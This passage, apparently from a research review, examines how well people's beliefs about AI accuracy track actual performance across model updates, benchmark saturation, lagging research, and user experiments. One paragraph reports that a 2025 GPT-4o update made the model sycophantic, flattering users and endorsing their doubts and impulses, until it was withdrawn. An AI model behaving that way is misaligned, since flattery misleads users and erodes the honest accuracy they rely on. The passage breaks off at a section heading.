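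The mix of tasks people give AI is likely to shift whenever systems improve. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Programmers who respond by handing over longer tasks may see the same failure rate as before, even though the agent does much better on any fixed list of tasks. Trials can also lose some tasks, because some developers now refuse to work without AI. Researchers cannot simply sort tasks by how hard they look, because leading systems manage some very difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, a pattern Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" performance. To hold difficulty constant, researchers have to measure it on the system itself, and an update can change how the tasks rank.

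### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The most widely discussed measurement of a change between versions is now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute over it shows how hard it is to separate the effects of version, configuration and task mix. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one of eight tasks, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and they were tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers.

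Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Someone who knew the March figures and didn't update their beliefs would have overestimated GPT-4 by 33 percentage points in June and underestimated GPT-3.5 by 27.

Much of GPT-4's fall came from a change in how it responded to one instruction, which was to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its working, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it usually gave only a yes or no, averaging about four characters. When Chen and his coauthors left the instruction out, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. The update lowered the score by 33 points with the instruction and by 9 without it. The prompt is part of the configuration, so even the effect of a version change depends on which prompt is used.

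The result spread quickly as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "composite". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". The March version also listed the divisors to try but didn't do the divisions. In their view, both versions were guessing, so the results showed a change in GPT-4's behavior but not in its capability.

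The composite numbers that Chen and his coauthors later added don't fully settle the question, because the two teams chose different kinds. Chen's team drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, so the last digit alone shows that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. This difference probably explains much of why the March version scored 84% on one test and seemed to do no better than guessing on the other.

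Results on another of the later tasks are harder to explain by guessing. The models had to count the "happy numbers" in a short range, which involves repeatedly squaring digits and adding the results. GPT-4 got the exact count right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June, when it again skipped the working. The March version must have been doing some real arithmetic. The accuracy scores cannot show whether the June version had lost that ability or only needed a different prompt to use it.

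The distinction between a model's capability and its behavior makes little difference to someone who keeps using the same prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people work out by trial and error which prompts suit their purposes, and that an update can make those prompts stop working. User calibration concerns performance in use, so a change in behavior counts as a change in actual accuracy for everyone whose configuration it affects, but it doesn't show that the model became worse in general. James Zou, one of the paper's three authors, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

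Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a model's capabilities to stay much the same from one update to the next. They reasoned that models acquire capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive stage that developers don't repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly affects behavior. But by 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements were increasingly coming from work done after pre-training and from letting models use more computing power on each answer. An update can now change what a system can do even when its name stays the same.

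The episode also shows that beliefs can change without any change in the system. Many enthusiasts had decided from their own use that GPT-4 was getting worse before anyone published figures. Skeptics suggested instead that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it. If so, perceived accuracy would fall while actual accuracy stayed the same, and a survey of beliefs alone couldn't distinguish this from a real decline.

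### Updates that users don't hear about

Chen and his coauthors could compare two versions because OpenAI had kept both available to programmers under dated names, but people who use a chatbot seldom get that choice. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then started to withdraw the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same model name. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on.

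The small group of users who tried that update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. An update might therefore raise people's opinion of a chatbot's answers even if the answers are no more accurate, or are less accurate, than before.

Performance can also change when the model itself doesn't. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints about its coding tool in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model:

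- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. Long waits had made the tool appear frozen.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that, in any session left idle for over an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered results on one evaluation by 3%.

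Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so two people using the same named model on the same day could have gotten different accuracy and held different but correct beliefs about it.

Anthropic had usage records and its own tests, but it still found the first complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. An outside researcher who surveyed users once a month would have been very unlikely to identify the right cause of a dip in users' estimates. Telling users about a change doesn't guarantee that they act on it. Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting in a notice inside the tool and made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. Whether people revise their beliefs after an update is a separate question that takes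 experiments over many rounds to answer.

Programmers usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. They can often "pin" a version by requesting a dated snapshot that the provider promises not to change. To check whether providers keep these promises, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 API endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely openings of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal range.

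The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files so that other companies can host them. They detected none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. If changes are equally likely at any time, a study that relies on one typical endpoint for three months has roughly a one in five chance of a change partway through. The risk varies a good deal by provider. The method works only where a provider reveals these probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues found for 23% of the endpoints they could reach through a large API marketplace. It also can't show whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. *Token-Efficient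 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies, and reports using it on 131 endpoints, so access to the probabilities may matter less in future.

Developers' documentation leaves out much of the history of how their models change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose about changes after release. All nine offered version names through their APIs, but only five documented a way to pin a snapshot, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each general name refers to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", stayed the same for 19 months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the seven developers that also run a public chatbot disclosed which snapshot it was using.

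The last of these findings is the most serious for research on user calibration, because the public forms its beliefs mostly by using chatbots. A researcher can measure the accuracy of a pinned snapshot and ask people about "ChatGPT", but can't confirm that the two are the same system. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders check whether the model being served is the one described in its published evaluations. One person did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence. The scores measure only disclosure, so a developer that discloses little may not be changing its system much.

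A pinned snapshot gives researchers a stable accuracy figure for a system that people may no longer use. The live chatbot is the one people have in mind, but it may change between the first participant and the last. Snapshots also expire, so a team that surveys people first may be unable to measure accuracy later. The safest course is to grade a sample of the live system's answers on the same days that people state their beliefs, and to save those answers with the date and settings.

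Even then the marking may be wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave two models 100 general-knowledge questions and scored the replies automatically against an answer key. DeepSeek Flash scored 86% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88%. The researchers then read every answer marked wrong, found several that were correct, and dropped one disputed question, which raised the scores to 90.9% and 91.9%. Someone who believed that DeepSeek Flash got 90% right would have appeared to overestimate it by 4 points before the correction and to underestimate it by about 1 point afterwards, though neither the model nor the belief had changed. That swing is as large as the paralegal's final gap.

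### Research that lags behind the systems

Doctors, teachers and officials may also base their beliefs about AI on published research, and researchers who study user calibration may take their accuracy figures from it. *Frontier Lag* measures how far the systems in such research trail the most capable ones. Its researchers took 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. The records matched search terms for language models and dated from January 2022 to April 2026. The researchers kept 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or legal reasoning. A language model screened the records and extracted the details, and human coders checked a sample.

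The researchers measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, with GPT-5, released in August 2025, fixed at 150. For each paper, the researchers calculated the gap by subtracting the score of the highest-scoring model it tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

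Across the 12,668 papers that the researchers could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version and a product tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Around 17% of papers had tested the best model of the day, but in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of those 810 papers said only "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5 by default. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the overall median to 9.01.

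The date of testing is a larger source of uncertainty. Only 18.4% of the full texts the researchers could read gave one. For the rest, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83, because the frontier was lower at the earlier date. Assuming no delay raised it to 14.84.

For the 746 papers with both a stated date and a scored model, the gap can be calculated without assuming a delay. Their median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. This is close to the result for a one-year delay, which suggests that 180 days may be too short. But papers that give dates may differ from those that don't. For example, 28% of papers in medicine gave dates, compared with 5% in coding. The evidence that papers typically test models behind the frontier is good, but the evidence that the gap is 10 points is much weaker.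 The gap grew over time under every assumed delay.

The 14.84 may be the most relevant of these figures for a reader. It roughly compares the tested model with the best one available on the day the paper appears, the first day anyone could form a belief by reading it.

Besides using older models, researchers add to the lag by testing a cheaper model when its stronger sibling is already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The audit puts the resulting median shortfall at 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers this applies to, but that figure is sensitive to a single release date. Most of those papers involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which count as siblings only if they were released at most 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day to match OpenAI's records lowers the median to 8.54.

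Unreported settings add to the uncertainty. Among papers on models with an optional extended reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts specified whether it was on. Readers often can't tell whether a result came from the same configuration they have used themselves.

Readers may not realize that results depend on the model and settings tested, because many abstracts word their conclusions too broadly. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Someone who reads that AI fails at a task may believe this of every current system, when the evidence concerned one model at one setting. If researchers then ask this person about "AI" and compare the answer with a recent score, they will find underestimation, even if the person remembers the research perfectly.

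The researchers warn that a result from an old model may still hold for the best one. They repeated none of the experiments, so they don't know how many of the conclusions a newer model would overturn. They also found evidence against the idea that outdated models are the main reason for unfavorable findings. If that were true, papers with negative conclusions should lag further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no reliable difference.

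### Tests that become too easy

Researchers can avoid relying on old papers by giving every new version the same test, but over several years this leads to *saturation*, where several models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

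A yearly survey might ask people how many of 100 fixed questions the current chatbot would answer correctly. If successive versions get 70, 88, 97 and 99 right and the average guess is 90 every year, the signed gap (guess minus score) goes from +20 to +2, −7 and −9. On these questions, the public has gone from overestimating the chatbot to underestimating it. But people may by now be using it mainly for harder work, on which a guess of 90% could be far too high.

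When a system scores near the maximum, the measured gap partly reflects the limits of the scale. If the system gets 97% right, people can overestimate it by at most 3 points but can underestimate it by much more, so careless or hesitant answers will pull the average gap toward underestimation. Progress that users would notice is also hard to detect in the scores. Going from 97 to 99 correct answers out of 100 removes two-thirds of the errors, which could change how often someone needs to check the system's work, but a two-answer difference is well within sampling error.

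When researchers replace the test with a harder one, the gaps measured before and after the switch are not directly comparable. Suppose the version that scored 97% on the old test gets 45% on the new one, and people guess 80% for the new questions. The gap jumps from −7 to +35 with no change in the system. In the terms of the paralegal's example, the whole jump comes from the change in task mix and people's failure to allow for it. Researchers can separate the effect of the new test from changes in the system by running both tests on the same version for a while and asking people about each. They can then measure how much the switch shifts the gap before they retire the old test.

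Item response theory is a more general way to connect tests. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how capable each model is, which puts models that took partly different tests on one scale. This extends the record of what systems can do, but people give their estimates as percentages, which can't be subtracted from scores on this scale. To calculate a gap, a researcher has to choose a fixed set of tasks, convert each model's capability into an expected share of correct answers on them, and ask people about the same tasks.

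The way models reach their answers on saturated tests may still contain useful information. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, researchers took questions that the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved. They had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions from different systems, then used its judgments to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The average squared error was about a fifth of that for predictions based on the saturated scores alone.

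The method was less dependable for earlier years. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the scores alone in four of ten test periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, when these arrived in early 2025. If the gap were tracked over time using these estimates, users would appear to overestimate the new models just when the systems had improved sharply.

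## Experiments in which people judge one fixed system

Researchers can avoid the problem of a changing system by collecting a set of its answers once, marking each one right or wrong, and showing the same answers to every participant. They then know the system's exact accuracy on those answers. If two participants give different estimates for the same answers, the difference comes from the participants or from how the researchers presented the answers. Researchers can easily vary the presentation, for example by showing one group a confidently worded answer and another group the same answer worded doubtfully.

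However, the known accuracy covers only the answers in the set, and the researchers' choice of those answers can determine whether people appear to overestimate or underestimate the system.

### Reading explanations for signs of error

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They released the study in 2024, and UC Irvine (2025), their university, announced its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following January. The experiment had four steps:

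1. The researchers put thousands of questions to a model and recorded its confidence in each answer. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".
2. They picked questions on which the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. This left 350 multiple-choice questions for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for a third, GPT-4o mini.
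3. They had the model write an explanation of each answer.
4. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's explanations and stated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's own confidence.

The study had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Of these, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations. The table compares these participants' confidence with the models' confidence, using AUC for discrimination and ECE for calibration.

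| Model | Questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC | Model's ECE | People's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right, so the models had information about their likely errors that was missing from the explanations. Self-rated expertise made little difference. With GPT-3.5, participants who thought they knew a topic well had an AUC of 0.60 on it, compared with 0.58 for the others.

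The discrimination gap appeared with all three models, but overestimation was much weaker with the one that answered trivia questions. The paper concludes that users consistently overestimated the models, but the evidence is strong only for the multiple-choice questions. On those, people's ECE was about twice the model's or more, mainly because they were overconfident in its answers. On the trivia questions, people's ECE was barely higher than the model's. A related measure that counts only overconfidence was 0.08 on the trivia questions, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 on the multiple-choice questions.

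The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had altered. Each answer came in one of nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with three lengths. The researchers assigned the styles without regard to how confident the model really was. Participants were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently, and in longer ones. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of certainty, while the long explanations typically ran from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with the nine-word responses (0.57).

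Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing ratings to simulate what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations where the model's confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" explanations where it was above 75%. In the filtered ratings, people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their ECE fell for all three models, from 0.26 to 0.15 for GPT-3.5.

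The simulation probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the improvement was a little over half as large. The doubtful explanations sometimes differed in content as well as tone. One began with doubt about answer A and ended with the claim that the correct answer was D. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite their ordinary explanations with more or less certainty, and the filtered results were similar.

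Participants who got better at recognizing doubtful answers did not give better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how confidence labels on AI advice affect people's decisions. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a scripted AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, high for right answers and low for wrong ones. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Advice with matching labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points,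 while advice with reversed labels raised it by 2.

This supports the simulation's main point, that people use confidence cues and benefit when the cues are informative. But every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles. Participants also saw both kinds of label in one session and had no way to tell which to believe. People might pay more attention to the labels if a system's labels were always informative.

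### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are all outdated, so the figures in the table are not a reliable guide to current chatbots. Newer research measures people's beliefs and AI performance separately.

The models' discrimination results still look typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a review, finds that AUC for models' confidence mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

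There is less evidence on the human side. The user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is similar in design to the one by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each misjudgment. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering, while others saw arguments both for and against the answer. But participants said only whether they thought each answer was correct, so their responses don't show whether they were 60% or 95% confident.

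*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests one reason a model's visible reasoning may not help much. Participants read chains of reasoning in which the researchers had planted errors. Those who agreed with the model's verdict trusted it more and noticed fewer errors. If people check reasoning mainly when they disagree with the conclusion, a newer model's mistakes won't necessarily be easier to spot, even if it shows more of its reasoning.

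### An AI that people underestimated

People don't overestimate every AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents judged 160 photographs of faces. The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the AI's advice. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was correct for 76.3% of the faces. After the last face, participants estimated how often the AI had been right.

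Before they started, 188 participants read that the AI was right approximately 76% of the time and that this was better than most humans. The other 189 read nothing about its accuracy. The informed group's average estimate was 68.2% and the uninformed group's was 67.0%, so their signed gaps were about −8 and −9 points. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The information did bring individual beliefs closer to the truth. The average distance between a person's estimate and the AI's actual accuracy was 18.4 points in the uninformed group and 13.8 in the informed group. In both groups, some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors partly canceled in the signed gap.

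The underestimation was concentrated in one of the two verdicts:

| | Actual accuracy | Informed group's belief | Uninformed group's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI said "Over 21" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 65.1% |
| When the AI said "Under 21" | 80.0% | 62.2% | 58.3% |

Both groups thought "Over 21" was the more dependable verdict, but it was the less dependable one. The success rates shown to the first group may have encouraged this mistake. The AI was right for about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21, which makes "Over 21" sound safer. But suppose the AI judges 100 people of each kind. It gives the verdict "Over 21" to about 83 of the older people and 30 of the younger ones, so 83 of 113 such verdicts are right, or 73%. It gives the verdict "Under 21" to about 70 of the younger people and 17 of the older ones, so 70 of 87 are right, or 80%. The success rates can't be the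 main cause of the mistake, though, because the uninformed group made it without seeing them.

People also made too little use of the AI. Their first judgments were right 61.8% of the time, and their revised ones 66.2%. If they had adopted every one of the AI's verdicts, they would have been right 76.3% of the time. People could earn a bonus for their judgments about faces but not for their answer about the AI's accuracy, so they may have answered that question with less care.

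### Why the error changes direction

The two experiments differed in how much people could compare the AI's answers with their own opinions. Most people feel able to judge whether someone looks over 21, so when the AI disagrees with them, they may count that as the AI's mistake. If participants were right 62% of the time and the AI 76%, and their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 56% of the faces, which is the accuracy someone would have given the AI if they treated their own judgment as the truth. Some faces were probably hard for both, which would make agreement more common, but the comparison would still lower estimates of the AI's accuracy. The participants reading GPT-3.5's and PaLM 2's explanations had much less to compare the answers with, since they typically expected to get only 30% to 45% of such questions right, depending on the topic.

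The age AI also gave a four-word verdict, while the language models gave fluent explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when they didn't help people find errors, so fluency could account for some of the difference in direction. But nobody tested whether people would rate the age AI more highly if it gave a paragraph of reasoning, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Selecting unusually hard questions can also exaggerate how much people overestimate a model. Steyvers and colleagues needed enough questions on which the models had low confidence, and models often get those wrong. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions it first answered, but on only 63% of the 336 selected for the experiment. Someone who knew the 85% figure and applied it to every selected question would have appeared to overestimate the model by 22 points. For GPT-3.5, the selection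 lowered accuracy from 63% to 55%. For PaLM 2, it made almost no difference (51% and 50%), yet people's ECE was highest for that model, so the selection doesn't explain all of the overestimation.

People may underestimate or overestimate a system's accuracy depending on the kind of mistakes it makes, even when its actual accuracy stays the same. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people watched programs sort sentences into categories. Each program got 22 of 30 sentences right, or 73%. People estimated a program's accuracy at 66% on average when its mistakes were on easy sentences, and at 78% when they were on sentences that were impossible to classify. People seem to give more weight to errors that a person would never make than to errors anybody could make. Language models sometimes fail at simple tasks while managing difficult ones, so people may underestimate them after seeing a few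 silly mistakes.

A simpler explanation for many of these results is that people may rate almost any AI at around 70%. They would then overestimate GPT-3.5, which was right about half the time in the experiment, and underestimate the age AI, which was right three-quarters of the time. This would be an example of what Lee and See call poor resolution, since beliefs would hardly change with the system's capability. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the studies differ in much besides the AI's accuracy. The explanation is also incomplete, since the sentence experiment moved estimates by 12 points without changing the AI's accuracy.

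A better test varies accuracy while keeping the task the same. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people had help from an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. They agreed more often with the more accurate AI, even when the researchers had told them it was only 60% accurate. People can evidently notice differences in accuracy, at least when they are as large as 30 percentage points, though agreement is only indirect evidence of what people believe.

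### Telling people about a system's limits

If people misjudge a system, an obvious remedy is to tell them where it fails. Ventura and colleagues tested this in the skin-image experiment, after preregistering their hypotheses and methods. The 418 participants were a representative sample of UK adults. For each of 15 images, they saw a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas of the image that influenced the prediction.

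The participants first read one of five introductions to the system:

- one with no examples
- one with examples of confident predictions
- one with examples of unconfident predictions
- one with an example of each
- one with an example of each and a demonstration of the system's limits, which showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction even though the lesion was the same

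The researchers expected the fifth introduction to produce the best calibration, but the results only partly supported this. It changed people's case-by-case ratings compared with the introduction without examples, though not consistently across performance measures. It had no reliable effect on answers to the trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as a general tendency to trust AI. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference.

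Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand, but people's accuracy estimates support this only slightly. The set of 15 cases accounted for 6.8% of the variation in the estimates, and the introduction added 5.0%. The difference was much larger for how far the estimates were from the system's measured performance, where the set of cases accounted for about a third of the variation and the introduction added about 3%. However, part of that third comes from how the distances were calculated. Most of the performance measures differed from one set of cases to another, so the distances would have differed even if everyone had answered 70% every time.

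People's average estimate of the system's accuracy, 72%, was not far off. In four of the five groups, the average estimate did not differ significantly from the system's accuracy on the cases people had seen. As with the trust questionnaire, this may be a coincidence, because a general habit of answering "about 70%" would produce the same match.

### Whether people understand a stated accuracy

Developers could also publish an accuracy figure. This helps only if people understand the figure, believe it and apply it to the answer they are judging, and experiments have found problems with each step.

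An early study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), asked people to spot deceptive texts with help from a program. The researchers varied the program's claimed accuracy from 87% down to 50%, and trust fell only a little as the figure dropped. People trusted the program more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance with two options, than when given no figure. This effect disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency. Some people had apparently taken a percentage as a recommendation without considering what it meant.

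*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed for themselves. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) summarize this line of work, in which people predicted whether someone would want a second date, in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. With no stated accuracy, about 75% of people's final decisions agreed with the model. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% did not change this, and stating 90% or 95% raised agreement only to 80%. Once people had seen how accurate the model was, the stated figure no longer had an effect.

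He and colleagues suspected that people respond so weakly because percentages are hard to grasp, so they tried explaining the figure with analogies. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve loans, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

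Neither the figure nor the analogies had a significant effect on how much people relied on the AI. The first two groups' final decisions were right 54% and 55% of the time, and the analogy group's were right 48% of the time. The AI was right in seven of the ten cases, so all three groups would have done better by always following it. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw all three types of analogy, and again the analogies did not lead to appropriate reliance.

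An analogy helps people judge the AI only if they have accurate beliefs about what the AI is being compared to. Some participants had never taken a French train, and one considered French trains highly efficient. Another participant distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the AI.

He and colleagues think the more likely reason for under-reliance is that people overestimated their own ability to judge loans. That would fit the pilot study, in which unaided participants got only 43% of the cases right. But this explanation is untested. The researchers measured trust and reliance but didn't ask people how often they thought the AI was right, so they can't say whether the 75% figure changed anyone's belief.

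In the age experiment, Kovach and colleagues told one group the AI's accuracy and later asked people to estimate it, which the loan experiment didn't do. Individual estimates were closer to the truth in the informed group, but their average was still about 8 points too low, and the two groups revised their judgments in much the same way after seeing the AI's advice. The study doesn't show whether informed people who gave a lower figure an hour later had forgotten the correct one, doubted it, or thought that the AI had done worse than usual on the faces they saw.

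### What a frozen system leaves out

These experiments give participants little chance to learn. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but only the researchers knew the diagnoses, so participants couldn't check the predictions. In the age experiment, people went straight from one face to the next, and their accuracy showed no clear trend over 160 rounds. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rate their trust in a chatbot after reading a single conversation, then rate it again after finding out whether the chatbot's answer was correct. This measures how people react to one success or failure, but a person who uses a chatbot every day sees many of both.

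The researchers also choose the tasks. In daily use, people decide what to ask, often know something about the subject and can look up an answer that seems odd. Participants in the trivia experiment were told not to look anything up. Someone who uses a chatbot only for work they can check may know its accuracy on that work very well but misjudge it in an experiment on physics or world history.

Experiments on one fixed system also can't show whether people's beliefs keep up with changes in AI. Comparing experiments from different years doesn't solve this, because the tasks and participants usually change along with the system. For example, people overestimated GPT-3.5 in a 2024 study and underestimated an age classifier from 2018 or earlier in a 2026 study, but this doesn't mean that the public became more skeptical of AI between the two studies.

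## Experiments on how people generalize from a few answers

A general-purpose chatbot can attempt far more kinds of questions than any one person will ask it, so users infer from a few answers where else it will succeed. A tenant who got a good answer about notice periods may decide that the chatbot will also answer questions about deposits well, and perhaps questions about income tax. To study this inference, researchers show people how a system did on one question and ask them to predict how it will do on another.

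### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes generalization in two steps. A person first states how likely a model is to answer a certain question correctly (their prior belief). They then see how the model answered a different question and state the probability again (their posterior belief). The *human generalization function* is the rule that produces the posterior belief from what the person has seen. For example, someone generalizes from physics to arithmetic but not to Japanese literature if a correct physics answer raises their estimate for an arithmetic question from 60% to 75% but leaves their estimate for a literature question at 60%.

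People use these beliefs to decide what to ask. On a standard test, the tester fixes the questions in advance:

test performance = sum over questions of (question's share of the test) × (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong)

In daily use the user picks the questions, and the choice depends on what the user thinks the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a second quantity:

human-deployed performance = sum over questions of (question's share of what the user gives this model) × (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

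One simple version assumes that people give a model every question they believe it has more than, say, a 90% chance of answering correctly. Their beliefs then determine which questions the model gets, so a wrong belief can change how accurate the model is for them.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else, and its user realizes this after a few tries. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Its user sees some good answers and concludes that it can do mathematics in general. If that user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the results are as follows:

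| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| Score on a test with equal numbers of each | 33% | 67% |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All three |
| Share right in use | 100% | 67% |

Model 2 correctly answers every question that Model 1 does, plus others, but a larger share of the answers its user receives are wrong. The signed gap is zero for Model 1's user and +33 points for Model 2's user, who expects every answer to be right.

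Model 2's user is worse off than Model 1's only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. With ten questions of each kind, Model 1's user gets 10 right answers and no wrong ones, while Model 2's user gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If each right answer earns £1 and each wrong one loses £1, both users gain £10. A user who knew about Model 2's weakness would get 20 right answers from it and no wrong ones.

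Vafa and colleagues also prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, as long as the better model makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right. The proof imagines a user who gives the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. A higher test score therefore can't guarantee better results in use, but finding out how often real users choose so badly requires data.

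### Nineteen thousand judgments

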